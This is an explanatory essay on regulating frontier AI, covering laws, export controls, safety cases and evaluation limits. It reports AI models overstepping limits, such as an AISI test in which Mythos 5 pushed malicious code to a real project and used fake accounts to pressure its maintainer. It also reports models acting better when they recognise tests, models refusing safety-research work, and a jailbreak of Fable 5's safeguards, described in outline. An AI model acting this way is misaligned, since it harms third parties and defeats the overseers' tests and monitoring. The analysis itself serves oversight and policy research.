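Drug law does control one dangerous step before sale, the start of testing on people. The authorisation to train in *Certified Safe* would serve the same purpose but rest on weaker evidence. When a company asks the FDA to allow human trials, it already has a finished molecule and results from animals. An AI developer has no model to test before training, so the regulator would have to judge the developer's forecasts and security plan. At this stage, the scheme would therefore be a management-based rule.

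## Which approach do today's frontier AI rules take?

Most frontier AI rules are management-based. The European Union, California and New York require the largest AI developers to write a safety plan, follow it and report serious incidents, but none requires approval before a model goes on sale. The US federal government relies mainly on a voluntary review, but in June 2026 its use of export controls took two of Anthropic's models off the market for more than two weeks.

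### What each set of rules demands

| Rules | Who is covered | Main demands | Type of rule | Maximum fine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and its Code of Practice | Models presumed to carry "systemic risk", above 10^25 training operations | Assess and reduce the risks, test, secure the model, report incidents | Management-based, with a loose performance standard | €15 million or 3% of turnover, whichever is higher |
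| California's SB 53 | Developers of models above 10^26 operations, with most duties reserved for those with revenue over $500 million | Publish and follow a safety framework, report incidents | Management-based | $1 million per violation |
| New York's RAISE Act, from 1 January 2027 | Much the same companies as in California | Much the same, with faster incident reports | Management-based | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
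| US Executive Order 14409 | Models above a classified threshold of hacking ability | Nothing compulsory, but developers may let the government test a model early | Voluntary review | None |

The EU AI Act's duties for general-purpose models with systemic risk are separate from the prohibitions in Article 5. A provider must test its model, including by attacking it, assess and mitigate systemic risks, protect the model from theft and report serious incidents. The Act sets no numerical limit on the remaining risk. A Code of Practice published in July 2025 explains some of these duties in more detail. Companies don't have to sign it, but those that refuse must show that they comply with the Act in some other way.

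A company that signs the Code's safety chapter writes a framework covering at least four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; loss of human control; and harmful manipulation. For each, it defines tiers of risk, mostly by what a model can do. One tier might be "the model can guide a biology graduate with no laboratory experience through every step of making a known pathogen", and the company would list the safeguards it needs before releasing such a model. It then judges whether the remaining risk is acceptable and reports its reasoning to the Commission's AI Office. So the company sets its own performance standard, which the regulator can challenge. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine companies and order them to restrict or recall a model. Companies have until August 2027 to bring models that were already on sale in August 2025 into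 compliance.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, gives the regulator less to challenge. A large developer must publish a framework explaining how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risks. The law defines these as risks of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or causing more than $1 billion of damage in one incident. The developer must also send the state summaries of the risks from using its models internally. It has 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if somebody is in imminent danger. The state doesn't approve the framework, but the attorney general can sue a company that doesn't follow its own framework.

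This gives the company a reason to promise little. A court can enforce "We will not release a model that reaches this tier until two outside teams have failed to break its safeguards", but "We will consider appropriate safeguards" is almost impossible to break. A company may also weaken its framework if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. Public embarrassment is the main deterrent, and the fines add little. A company with a turnover of €10 billion risks a fine of up to €300 million in the EU, but only $1 million per violation in California.

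New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 after lawmakers agreed to amend it. The final version closely matches California's law, so companies don't have to follow two different safety regimes. But in New York, companies will have 72 hours to report an incident, and a new office in the state's financial regulator will oversee them.

The federal order differs most from the others. The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), signed on 2 June, told agencies to develop a classified test of models' hacking abilities. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". The developer of such a model can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners, whom the developer and the government choose together. The order states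 that nothing in this part authorises a compulsory licence or clearance for new models.

The threshold determines which models the government reviews, but the order doesn't set a level of safety that they must reach, so this isn't a performance standard either. The order also covers only hacking, leaving out biological weapons and all other dangers.

The US government could already test models under voluntary agreements with developers. According to NIST (2026), the US standards agency, companies often give the government's testing centre, CAISI, versions with safeguards reduced or removed. Testers can then see what a model can do and separately check how well the safeguards hide it.

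In September 2026 six companies also reached a voluntary safety accord with the White House. They promised internal controls, outside audits and reviews by a board committee. These commitments would amount to a management-based rule if anyone could enforce them, but Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, reports that the White House announced no enforcement mechanism. The companies have since agreed to hire an auditor by 31 December and to have minimum standards for their controls by 31 January 2027, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. The auditors have no deadline to finish their work, according to Stan (2026) in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*.

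### The outcome tests that lawmakers dropped

California nearly adopted something closer to a performance standard. SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, also required safety plans, but developers would have had to take reasonable care to avoid "critical harms" as well. Ball and Ramakrishnan summarise these as certain outcomes causing mass casualties or more than $500 million of damage. If a developer failed to take that care and such a harm followed, the attorney general could have sought damages. The bill would also have prohibited releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of causing or materially enabling a critical harm.

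Suppose criminals use a model to shut down a power grid and cause $600 million of damage, although the developer followed its published plan in every detail. Under SB 1047, the attorney general could have argued that a reasonable company would have had a better plan. Under SB 53, the developer has probably not broken the law if it also reported the incident and told the truth. The victims could still sue for negligence, but they would have to bring the case themselves and prove it without a statute written for the purpose.

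SB 1047's "reasonable care" requirement was a standard in Kaplow's sense, because a court would have decided afterwards what it required. It was also a weaker outcome test than a maximum injury rate, since a company that took reasonable care would not have been liable even for a disaster. In his veto message, Governor Newsom objected that the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models and could give the public a false sense of security. That objection would apply almost as well to SB 53, which he signed a year later.

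New York made a similar change. The RAISE Act that its legislature passed in June 2025 prohibited large developers from deploying a model if doing so would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The amended Act has no such prohibition. Developers reasonably objected to these tests because nobody had established what a careful frontier company does, and a jury might decide that only after a catastrophe. Without the tests, however, a company has less legal incentive to look for dangers its plan missed.

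### How Fable 5 was withdrawn and GPT-5.6 delayed

A week after the June order, Anthropic released two versions of the same underlying model. Mythos 5 went to a few trusted partners for defensive security work. Anthropic considers it better than any other model, and all but the most skilled people, at finding and exploiting software flaws. Fable 5 was released to everyone, with much stronger safeguards to block those abilities.

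Amazon researchers found a way around some of Fable's safeguards. They got it to identify several software flaws and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. The government learned of their report, and on 12 June the Commerce Department imposed export controls on both models.

| Date in 2026 | What the government did | What the company did |
|---|---|---|
| 12 June | Required a licence before foreign nationals could have access to Fable 5 or Mythos 5 | Anthropic suspended both models for everyone |
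| 25–26 June | Asked OpenAI to limit its next model, GPT-5.6, to approved partners | OpenAI began with a small preview |
| 26 June | Approved Mythos 5 for a set of American organisations | Anthropic restored their access |
| 30 June | Withdrew the licence requirement | Anthropic brought Fable 5 back the next day with a new filter |
| By 8 July | Lifted the limits on GPT-5.6 | OpenAI was free to release it widely |

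The Commerce Department's order restricted foreigners' access to Anthropic's models. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the order took effect at once and covered foreigners inside the United States as well as abroad. The company had no reliable way to check customers' nationality as they used the models, so it temporarily shut out everyone, including Americans, whom the order did not cover. The result was in effect a ban on the product.

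The legal basis was a 2018 export-control law. Bright Defense's *Claude Fable 5 Restored After U.S. Lifts Export Controls* relays a Reuters report that the department's letter cited the risk that military intelligence users in China, Russia and elsewhere could get the models. The law firm Greenberg Traurig calls this the first known use of export controls of this kind. The June order states that its text should not be read as a licensing scheme, but that did not stop the department from using a power it already had under another law.

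Anthropic disputed the danger. It reported that several weaker models, including one from OpenAI and one from China, found the same flaws, and that every model it tried, including its own small Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration code. By its account, the Amazon method got past the safeguards but did not reach the abilities that made Mythos worrying. Anthropic had a large commercial interest in that conclusion, but outsiders with the Amazon report could check it because the other models were available.

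The case for the government's action is that officials could not know on 12 June how far the method could be extended. Fable and Mythos share an underlying model, so a wider gap in the safeguards could have given anyone the abilities reserved for a few trusted partners. California's DMV also acted before any hearing when it barred Waymo from freeways in November 2026, but it was applying published regulations that explain how a company can object and get a restriction lifted. Anthropic said in June that it had not received detailed written support for the government's position, and Bright Defense found no published evidence threshold or appeal process.

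To settle the matter, Anthropic trained a new filter that it says blocks the Amazon method more than 99% of the time. The filter passes blocked requests to an older model, and it blocks harmless coding requests more often than before. Anthropic also promised designated officials early access to its most capable models and their safeguards, along with staff and computing power for joint research. Like Tesla's removal of the rolling stop, the new filter was fairly easy to check, because testers could repeat a known method and count the failures, but the 99% figure doesn't apply to methods that nobody has found yet.

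OpenAI's case was legally different. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) reports that two White House offices asked for the limit, the first time the government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before launch. Fortune (2026) quotes OpenAI's announcement that it was starting with a limited preview "at their request". The preview began with 20 partners, and Quartz (2026) reports that Sam Altman told staff the government was approving access "customer by customer".

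Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports that when the limits ended, a White House official denied giving OpenAI approval, saying none was needed. That may be legally correct, but the request came 13 days after the government had in effect taken a competitor's best models off the market, so OpenAI had good reason to treat it as more than a suggestion.

### A standard that nobody outside can read

OpenAI complained that companies and the government were operating before the standards promised in the June order were ready. The White House said it finished its framework for reviewing models by the August deadline, but it did not publish the framework. The Next Web reports that only the test and the threshold for coverage are classified, and that the White House chose to keep the rest private too. *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026) reports that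 only a select group of companies would know the details.

In *The Many Open Questions*, Conner (2026) calls the arrangement a "de facto" licensing system. He wrote that, as of October, outsiders still did not know which models it covered, who had seen the framework, or whether it prevented companies from sharing models with foreign governments. The last question matters to bodies such as Britain's AI Security Institute, which also tests frontier models. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) calls for verifiable evidence instead of trust in institutions.

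Secrecy also affects competition, because a large company that has read the framework can design its next model and launch date around it, while a small one without access has to guess at its contents. A coalition from the left and the right asked for the framework to be published, and Stan (2026) points out in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* that open-source developers were largely left out of the preview.

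The government has good reason to keep part of the framework secret. A developer who had seen the hacking problems used in its tests could train a model to do badly on them, much as Volkswagen programmed its engines to recognise the laboratory test. A list of the problems might also help attackers. But the White House could keep the problems secret and still explain which kinds of ability bring a model under review, what evidence would justify delaying it, and how a company can object.

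Anthropic has proposed a standard for one part of the problem. With Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others, it is drafting a way to score "jailbreaks", meaning techniques that get past a model's safeguards. The draft considers four things:

- how much ability the technique adds beyond existing tools
- how many kinds of attack it works for
- how much effort it takes to turn it into a real attack
- how easily somebody could find it

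The Amazon method would score low on the first criterion if Anthropic's tests are right, because weaker models could do the same work. Anthropic drafted these criteria after the dispute, and they support its position, so a government would want to test them on other cases before adopting them. Still, they are more than either side had in June, when, according to Anthropic, governments had no agreed standard for when to act.

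### Broad principles first, detailed rules later

Lawmakers sometimes make requirements vague on purpose. *From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) recommends that they begin with broad principles for frontier AI and make them more specific as they learn. A principle might be that "frontier AI systems should be safe and secure", while a rule would require developers to test for dangerous capabilities by following a named protocol. Kaplow calls such principles standards. The choice between principles and rules is separate from the choice between means and ends. For example, "keep your risks under review" is a vague management-based requirement, and "cause no unreasonable harm" is a vague performance standard.

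A principle could become a rule over time. For example, a law might at first require developers to protect a model's weights adequately. After a few years of inspections, the regulator might require protection good enough to stop a well-funded criminal gang. Later, it might require that no single employee can copy the weights and that the company logs every attempt. Each version is easier to enforce than the last but more likely to miss a new kind of theft.

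Schuett and colleagues attach two conditions to starting with principles. Regulators and outside experts must watch closely how companies apply them, and governments must urgently build up their own expertise. Their case also rests on seven assumptions, which they set out openly:

- The risks are poorly understood and changing quickly.
- Many safety practices are still new.
- Developers are in the best position to invent better ones.
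- Developers' incentives don't match the public interest.
- Regulators lack expertise and information.
- Regulators are nevertheless better at judging a company's practices than at writing detailed rules.
- Developers can cope with uncertainty about what the law requires.

The paper accepts that someone who rejects these assumptions might prefer more detailed rules from the start. The assumptions about regulators are in some tension, because an agency that lacks expertise and information may also be bad at judging whether a company's practices are adequate. New Zealand's poorly trained building certifiers had that problem. The recommendation to build expertise therefore can't be put off.

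The events of 2026 also cast doubt on the last assumption. Anthropic lost more than two weeks of sales of its newest model and then asked for strong regulation and a "durable, transparent process". A smaller developer with one product might not survive such an interruption.

Lawmakers have followed the advice to start with principles more closely than they have met the conditions attached to it. The EU comes closest to doing both, since its AI Office can question a company's reasoning and the Code calls for outside evaluators to test many models. California's law requires companies to describe how they use outside assessors but doesn't require them to use any. If developers' incentives differ from the public's, this approach is most likely to fail when the law leaves the plan to the developer and assigns nobody to check its quality.

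### Counting operations

Each of these laws must also define whom it covers. California and New York set the threshold at 10^26 training operations, and the EU presumes systemic risk above 10^25. Training compute is an attractive measure because a company can estimate it before training begins, when nobody yet knows what the model will be able to do.

The threshold of 10^26 operations now misses some of the models it was meant to cover. Ball and Ramakrishnan noted in 2025 that OpenAI's small o3-mini matched the full-size o1 in mathematics and coding but was unlikely to have crossed the threshold. According to Kaplan's *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, used fewer than 10^26 operations. SB 53 requires a developer's framework to cover its "frontier models", those above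 the threshold, so a developer may be free to leave out some of its most capable models.

This gets worse every year as training becomes more efficient. Suppose developers need only a third as many operations each year as the year before to reach the same ability. A model that took 10^26 operations in 2024 would take about 1.1 × 10^25 in 2026, far below California's threshold and just above the EU's. By 2027 it would take about 3.7 × 10^24 and fall below both.

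It is also hard to agree on what to count. Ball and Ramakrishnan list several difficulties:

- Developers use one model to write training material for another, and the law has to say whether producing that material counts.
- Training runs often fail and restart from an earlier point, so some work happens twice.
- A model that keeps learning after release might never finish training.
- If a large model designs a more efficient one, the new model could fall below the line even though it depends on one that was above it.

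A company near the threshold could choose the answers that keep it below, and a regulator would have to audit its training records to find out whether it had. Ball and Ramakrishnan think such audits would take up scarce expertise without making anyone safer.

Legislators can make the threshold less rigid. The Commission may designate a model below the threshold as carrying systemic risk if it is similarly capable to those above it, and a company may argue that its model doesn't carry systemic risk despite exceeding the threshold. California's technology department must recommend each year, starting in 2027, whether to update the definitions. The federal order avoids the problem by testing for hacking ability directly. But a developer who hasn't seen the federal threshold may not know whether its model meets it, while any company can count its operations and compare them with California's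 published threshold.

### Covering the company instead of the model

Ball and Ramakrishnan would focus regulation largely on companies rather than on which models are dangerous. Their proposed law would apply to companies that spend more than a certain amount each year on AI research or computing power. They compare this to finance and insurance, where American regulators have long supervised the firm because its products change too quickly to approve one at a time. They expect the law to cover five to ten firms in the United States.

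Ball and Ramakrishnan argue this partly because some of the dangers don't belong to any one model. A company might fail to notice an employee sabotaging its safety systems, or let a rival steal a discovery that makes training far cheaper. Dangerous properties may also appear during training, before anyone has measured the model. A regulator that already supervises the company can ask about all of this without first proving that a particular model has crossed a threshold. They think gathering such evidence may be the main job of frontier regulation for now.

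California's and New York's laws partly regulate the company rather than the model. Their $500 million revenue test applies to the company, and California's duty to report on internal use covers risks that arise before any sale. But both laws still apply only to companies with at least one model trained using more than 10^26 operations. Revenue is also a poor guide to danger, since a well-funded laboratory with nothing to sell could train a frontier model and avoid most of the duties, whereas a test based on spending would cover it.

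A spending test could needlessly cover a firm that spends billions on harmless research, though the burden would be small if the duties depended on what the firm was doing. It would also miss a small company that cheaply retrained a powerful open-weight model to remove its safeguards. Ball and Ramakrishnan would have to rely on other laws for cases like that, and they accept that rules on models and uses still have a place.

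A law that targets companies can impose different kinds of requirements on them. Ball and Ramakrishnan deliberately leave this choice open, and their trigger would work equally well with a duty to publish a plan, a duty to take reasonable care or a ban on a named capability.

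## Can a regulator measure whether a frontier model is safe enough?

A regulator can measure this only in part. Testers can count how often a model misbehaves in a particular test, or time how long a particular team takes to break its safeguards. Nobody can yet turn those results into a reliable probability that the model will contribute to a catastrophe, which is what a regulator would most like to limit. A law with a real performance standard would have to set limits on something testers can observe, or accept an argument that the model is safe enough in place of a measurement.

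### Four things a standard could limit

The sample rules below use invented numbers. A token is a piece of a word, the unit in which a model reads and writes.

| What the standard limits | Sample wording |
|---|---|
| The probability of a harm | "The chance that the model contributes to an incident killing more than 50 people must be below one in a million per year." |
| A dangerous capability | "With 100 million tokens per attempt, the model must take over a simulated company network in fewer than 5% of attempts." |
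| The strength of safeguards | "Ten skilled testers, working 200 hours each, must get full answers to no more than one of 20 forbidden questions." |
| The rate of misbehaviour | "The model must exceed its instructions in fewer than one in 1,000 test tasks." |

Only the first rule limits the harm itself. The others limit things that contribute to it. Suppose 1,000 people a year seriously try to use a model for a deadly attack, the safeguards stop 99.9% of them, and 1% of those who get the model's full help succeed. The expected number of successful attacks is then 1,000 × 0.001 × 0.01 = 0.01 a year, or one every 100 years. Testers can estimate how often the safeguards hold, and perhaps how much the model helps. But they can't measure how many people will try by testing the model, and if their estimate of that number is ten times too low, the expected number of attacks will also be ten times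 too low.

A capability is easier to test, but someone has to decide how much of it is dangerous. In *Frontier AI Regulation*, an early proposal for safety standards, Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues (2023) gave examples of dangerous capabilities, such as enabling a non-expert to make a new biological weapon, but accepted that it was unclear where to draw the line. Companies have since set their own thresholds, and they change them. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) updated the company's thresholds for automated AI research and for new biological and chemical weapons. A company may have good reasons for such a change, but a regulator that relied on the company's thresholds would be letting it change the standard it has to meet.

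A capability limit also applies equally to a model with strong safeguards and one with none. A safeguard test, however, counts every forbidden answer as a failure, even if a weaker model would have given the same one. When Amazon's researchers got past Fable 5's safeguards, Anthropic and the US government disagreed over whether such answers should count as failures.

### How a safety case works

A safety case combines several kinds of evidence in one argument. The developer makes a claim about a stated use, divides it into smaller claims, and gives evidence for each. California already asks driverless-car companies to describe a safety case, and Britain has required them for offshore oil and gas installations since the early 1990s, after the explosion of the Piper Alpha platform killed 167 people.

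For a coding assistant sold to the public, the main claim might be that the yearly chance of its helping somebody black out a city is below one in 10,000. The developer could support this with three smaller claims:

- The model rarely manages such an attack in simulations.
- Filters block nearly everyone who asks for help with one.
- Staff notice and close the accounts of people who get past the filters before they can finish.

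A critic can challenge each claim separately, for example by showing that the simulated power grid was unlike a real one. The argument applies to a stated use, so the developer has to revise it if the assistant will now work unattended for days.

Anthropic's report follows this structure. Its section on misalignment, meaning a model acting against the intentions of the people responsible for it, rests on eight numbered claims. One is that the models are unlikely to have strong hidden abilities. Another is that they are very unlikely to be severely misaligned in all their behaviour without Anthropic knowing. Others concern how likely Anthropic's safeguards are to prevent a catastrophe if a model is misaligned.

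Most of the probabilities are given in words, such as "somewhat unlikely", which are hard to combine. If an argument depends on three things that are each "somewhat unlikely", a reader who takes the phrase to mean 30% will put the chance of all three at 2.7%, while one who takes it to mean 10% will put it at 0.1%. Words also make it hard to tell how much a risk has changed. In October 2025, *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) judged the risk from misaligned models to be "very low, but not fully negligible". By August 2026, Anthropic called it "low". That sounds like an increase, but outsiders can't tell whether the risk doubled or grew a hundredfold.

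Safety cases have failed badly in other industries when nobody challenged them. A British Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan in 2006, and all 14 people on board died. The official review found that the aircraft's safety case was full of errors, largely because the people preparing it had assumed the Nimrod was safe.

### What outside reviewers made of Anthropic's case

METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier models, has given Anthropic's arguments the kind of challenge the Nimrod's didn't get. In their October 2026 *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes agreed, as a best guess, that the risk was low, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They gave much less weight to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training, and called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out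 misalignment".

The argument that a model is safe because its abilities are limited gets weaker as models become more capable, and METR found the arguments that would have to replace it inadequate. Examples withheld from the public version also led Jurkovic and colleagues to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

They were also not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk if there were one. Nobody knows the false-pass rate, as defined in the earlier worked example. Researchers can estimate it by deliberately training models to misbehave and seeing whether the usual checks catch them, and Anthropic cites its experience with "adversarially-designed training processes" in support of one claim. But checks that catch planted faults may miss faults that arise by accident.

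The October review was fairly light. It relied entirely on Anthropic's internal report, and Anthropic could have vetoed it but removed nothing. METR has also reviewed Anthropic's claims about a different danger, that models might automate research and development.

In May, METR (2026) accepted Anthropic's conclusion that this risk was very low for Claude Opus 4.6 and less capable models, but not the evidence for it. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey of how its staff used the model, and METR objected to the small sample and the way the questions were framed. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no". On the original report alone, METR would probably have disagreed with the conclusion. It accepted the conclusion because of evidence that appeared after the model's release, including METR's own tests and the absence of public reports that the model had automated any important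 field. A regulator deciding before release would not have had that evidence.

By November METR had much better access. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) again agreed that catastrophic risk was low, this time from the models Anthropic had in mid-July. But METR thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold for automated research. So even with extensive private data, two groups of specialists could not agree on whether a model had crossed a capability threshold.

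Secrecy is part of the difficulty. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers move faster. A regulator with legal powers could demand such evidence and keep it confidential, but that would not make the evidence any clearer. Much of the redacted material had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both organisations were unsure how to put it together.

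Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, thinks that people are discussing auditing and verification before the science can support them. An auditor needs a definite claim to check, and there are no settled methods for measuring whether a powerful AI system might try to undermine human control. On this view, researchers need to publish and criticise one another's evidence before anyone can write a good standard. This objection is strong against a limit on the probability of catastrophe, but weaker against a limit on how often filters fail against a known attack, because testers can already count those failures.

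### The test that reached real people

In July 2026 Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) was testing how well several models could hack by asking them to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. AISI had deliberately left the internet connection on, and the safeguards that normally block hacking were off. AISI's *Incident Report* explains that the institute tests models under permissive conditions to find out what they can do. On 28 July its security team noticed unusual data leaving its systems.

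Some of the models had sought help outside the simulation. In the worst case, Anthropic's Mythos 5 attempted a supply-chain attack, which means corrupting software that the intended target relies on. It submitted malicious code to a real open-source project and created fake accounts to pressure the project's volunteer maintainer into accepting it. The attempt failed, and AISI (2026) reports that nobody was harmed. The institute's technical report, as quoted on the programmer Willison's blog, records 19 cases of unsanctioned action on the live internet in 122 attempts at two challenges.

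Mythos 5 accounted for nine of those cases in 43 runs, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). That is 21%, though with so few runs the true rate could be anywhere from about 11% to 35%. Even the low end would exceed a limit of one in 1,000. But the rate was measured on a difficult hacking challenge with the safeguards off, and the rate for customers who want spreadsheet help could be thousands of times lower. A regulator would have to specify the tasks, since a company could meet almost any limit by choosing easy ones.

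Anthropic's records of some other incidents show how much a measured failure rate depends on which transcripts are counted. In these incidents, the instructions for a test described a simulation with no internet connection, but a configuration error had connected the Claude models to the internet, and they broke into real systems. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) describes two searches for such cases. The first covered about 141,000 transcripts and found three, or one in 47,000. Anthropic later found a fourth in transcripts that this search had missed. It then searched about 481 million transcripts and found only the same four, or one in 120 million. The second rate is about 2,500 times lower because the wider search included a huge number of transcripts in which a model had little or no opportunity to break into anything, not because the models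 had behaved better.

### Models that recognise tests

In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated the incident in simulations for AISI to examine one possible defence of Mythos 5, that it thought the exercise was a game. Mythos 5 often reasoned that the people it was attacking were simulated, but its grounds were invalid. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it answered that an attack would harm real people. Other companies' models gave similar results. The researchers advise testers to treat such behaviour as important evidence of a fault, even when a model's reasoning mentions a simulation.

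Good behaviour is harder to interpret. Newer Claude models attacked less often when AISI replayed the scenario, but they remarked more often that they were being tested. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether the improvement comes from better training or from the models recognising the test.

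Researchers have found since 2025 that leading models can often distinguish a test from ordinary use, and that some behave better when they do. A model that misbehaves in 2% of real tasks, but never when it recognises a test, can therefore pass a standard that allows 0.5% if it recognises enough of the tests.

| Share of tests the model recognises | Misbehaviour the tests would show | Result |
|---|---|---|
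| None | 2% | Fails |
| 50% | 1% | Fails |
| 80% | 0.4% | Passes |
| 99% | 0.02% | Passes |

The model is equally dangerous in every row. Running more tests would only make the regulator's wrong estimate more precise. The regulator could correct the estimate if it knew what share of tests the model recognised, but a model doesn't always mention its suspicions. Anthropic's risk report lists, as one of its limitations, the possibility that recognition is more common than the company believes. A model can learn to detect tests during training without anyone intending it, whereas Volkswagen's engineers had to program their cars to do so.

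Testers can make it harder for a model to recognize that it is being tested by building tests from records of real work. They can also look for signs of this recognition in the model's internal activity, although that method is still at an early stage. Until such methods are reliable, a regulator can learn much more from a failed test than from a passed one.

Some test results are neither a pass nor a fail. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, April 2026) tested whether four models would sabotage AI safety research. It found no confirmed sabotage, but some of the models frequently refused to do the work. When a model refuses, the tester gets no evidence of how it would have done the job.

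### Scores depend on effort

A capability score depends on how hard the testers try. AISI found that an earlier model's hacking scores rose as it allowed the model more computation. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* (2026) covers budgets of up to 100 million tokens per attempt, and Mythos Preview was still improving at that limit. A model could pass the sample capability rule with a budget of 10 million tokens and fail it with 100 million, and an attacker could use more tokens than the regulator did.

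The number of attempts also matters, as it does when an attacker tries to get past a safeguard. A model that succeeds only 5% of the time is too unreliable for ordinary work, but it can still break into a network if it can keep trying without setting off an alarm. AISI's simulated networks had no active defenders and no penalty for triggering alerts, so scores from these tests may overstate what the model could do against a well-defended company, while a small budget understates it.

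The results of testing a safeguard also depend on how the test is designed. In October 2026, AISI assessed open-weight models that work with proteins, whose developers can filter dangerous biology out of the training data. Filtering was effective, but it might not last if somebody trained the model further. A filtered model's test result therefore depends on how much further training the test includes.

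A regulator can deal with this by specifying the amount of testing effort in the rule, as the sample wordings do with tokens and hours. Two laboratories should then get similar results, which is roughly what American law requires of car-safety standards. The regulator would still have to guess how much effort real attackers will make, and update the guess as computing gets cheaper.

### A one-in-a-million harm

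A company needs about three million trials without a failure to be 95% confident that the failure rate is below one in a million, according to the formula that applied to Waymo's death rate. Whether this is practical depends on what counts as a trial.

| What "one in a million" refers to | Clean record needed |
|---|---|
| Ordinary conversations | 3 million conversations |
| Attacks by a skilled tester, at ten hours each | 15,000 years of full-time work |
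| Years of public use | 3 million years |

A developer could run three million automated conversations fairly quickly, but the result would not rule out much of the danger. At a rate of one harm per million conversations, a service that handles 100 million conversations a day would cause 100 harms a day. That might be tolerable for rude answers, but not for instructions for making a poison.

The regulator could instead demand a rate low enough that the company would expect less than one such harm a year. If the service handles N conversations a year, the rate has to be below 1/N, and the company needs about 3N conversations without a failure to show it. That is about three years of its own traffic, whatever the service's size, and by then it would probably have replaced the model several times. The calculation also assumes that the test conversations resemble real ones and that the model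 behaves the same way in both.

### How aviation and nuclear regulators manage

Regulators in other industries set targets that nobody could test directly, and there is good reason to think these regimes work. For a large airliner, each failure that would destroy the aircraft must have a probability of no more than about one in a billion per flight hour. A single aircraft would have to fly continuously for more than 340,000 years to demonstrate that.

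Regulators based the target on past accident rates. Earlier aircraft had roughly one serious accident per million flight hours, and system failures caused about a tenth of those, or one per ten million hours. Regulators assumed that systems could fail catastrophically in about 100 ways, and dividing the rate by 100 gives a target of one per billion flight hours for each.

Engineers use analysis to show that they have met the standard. They know from bench tests and service records how often a part fails, and they trace how failures could combine. If a flight computer and its backup each fail once in 100,000 hours, and the failures are independent, both will fail in the same hour about once in ten billion hours. The design must also ensure that no single failure, however unlikely, would be catastrophic.

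Nuclear regulators work in much the same way. The American target is that serious damage to a reactor's core should happen less than once in 10,000 reactor-years. Worldwide, there have been five such accidents (Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and three reactors at Fukushima) in roughly 20,000 reactor-years, or one in 4,000. The comparison is rough, since the American target did not apply in the Soviet Union or Japan, but it suggests that the real risk can exceed the target.

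Fukushima also shows why safeguards need to be independent. One tsunami flooded most of the backup generators, so systems that were supposed to fail separately failed together. A safety case for AI could go wrong in the same way. If three safeguards each fail once in 100 attempts and their failures are independent, all three will fail together once in a million attempts. A common weakness that defeats all three once in 1,000 attempts would make them fail together about 1,000 times as often. Developers run this risk because they increasingly use AI models to check AI models. In Anthropic's search for incidents, Claude reviewed 9.2 million transcripts of Claude's behaviour, and the company's risk report includes Claude's review of the risk assessment. Any blind spot the models share could affect both reviews.

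Still, an analysis can be worth doing even if nobody should trust its final number. In 1975 a large American study of reactor accidents concluded that small leaks and operators' mistakes were a bigger danger than the sudden break of a large pipe, which regulators had concentrated on. Reviewers found that the study understated its uncertainty, and in January 1979 the regulator withdrew its support for the study's summary. Two months later, a valve stuck open at Three Mile Island, the operators misread what was happening, and part of the core melted.

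### What frontier AI has so far

| What aviation and nuclear regulators rely on | What exists for frontier AI |
|---|---|
| Analysis of how failures lead to disaster | Early safety cases, with probabilities mostly in words |
| Failure rates of components | Failure rates of filters and monitors against particular attacks, but none for parts of the model itself |
| Incident reports and a record of use | A few detailed public accounts and new reporting duties, but no common measure of use |

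The largest gap is in component data. An engineer can test a pump on a bench and expect it to behave the same way in a power station, but nobody can divide a neural network into parts with known failure rates. The closest equivalent is the failure rates of the filters around a model, and those can change as soon as an attacker finds a new method.

Aviation regulators have a similar problem with ordinary software. They require a development process that gets stricter as the possible harm gets worse, with more checking of the code for a flight-control computer than for the cabin lights, but they don't ask for the probability that a program contains a fatal mistake. So rules about process cover the software, which is the part of an airliner that most resembles an AI model, although the aircraft as a whole has numerical targets. Even then, the analysis can rest on a bad assumption, as it did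 with the 737 MAX, when Boeing expected pilots to recognise and correct the software's fault within seconds.

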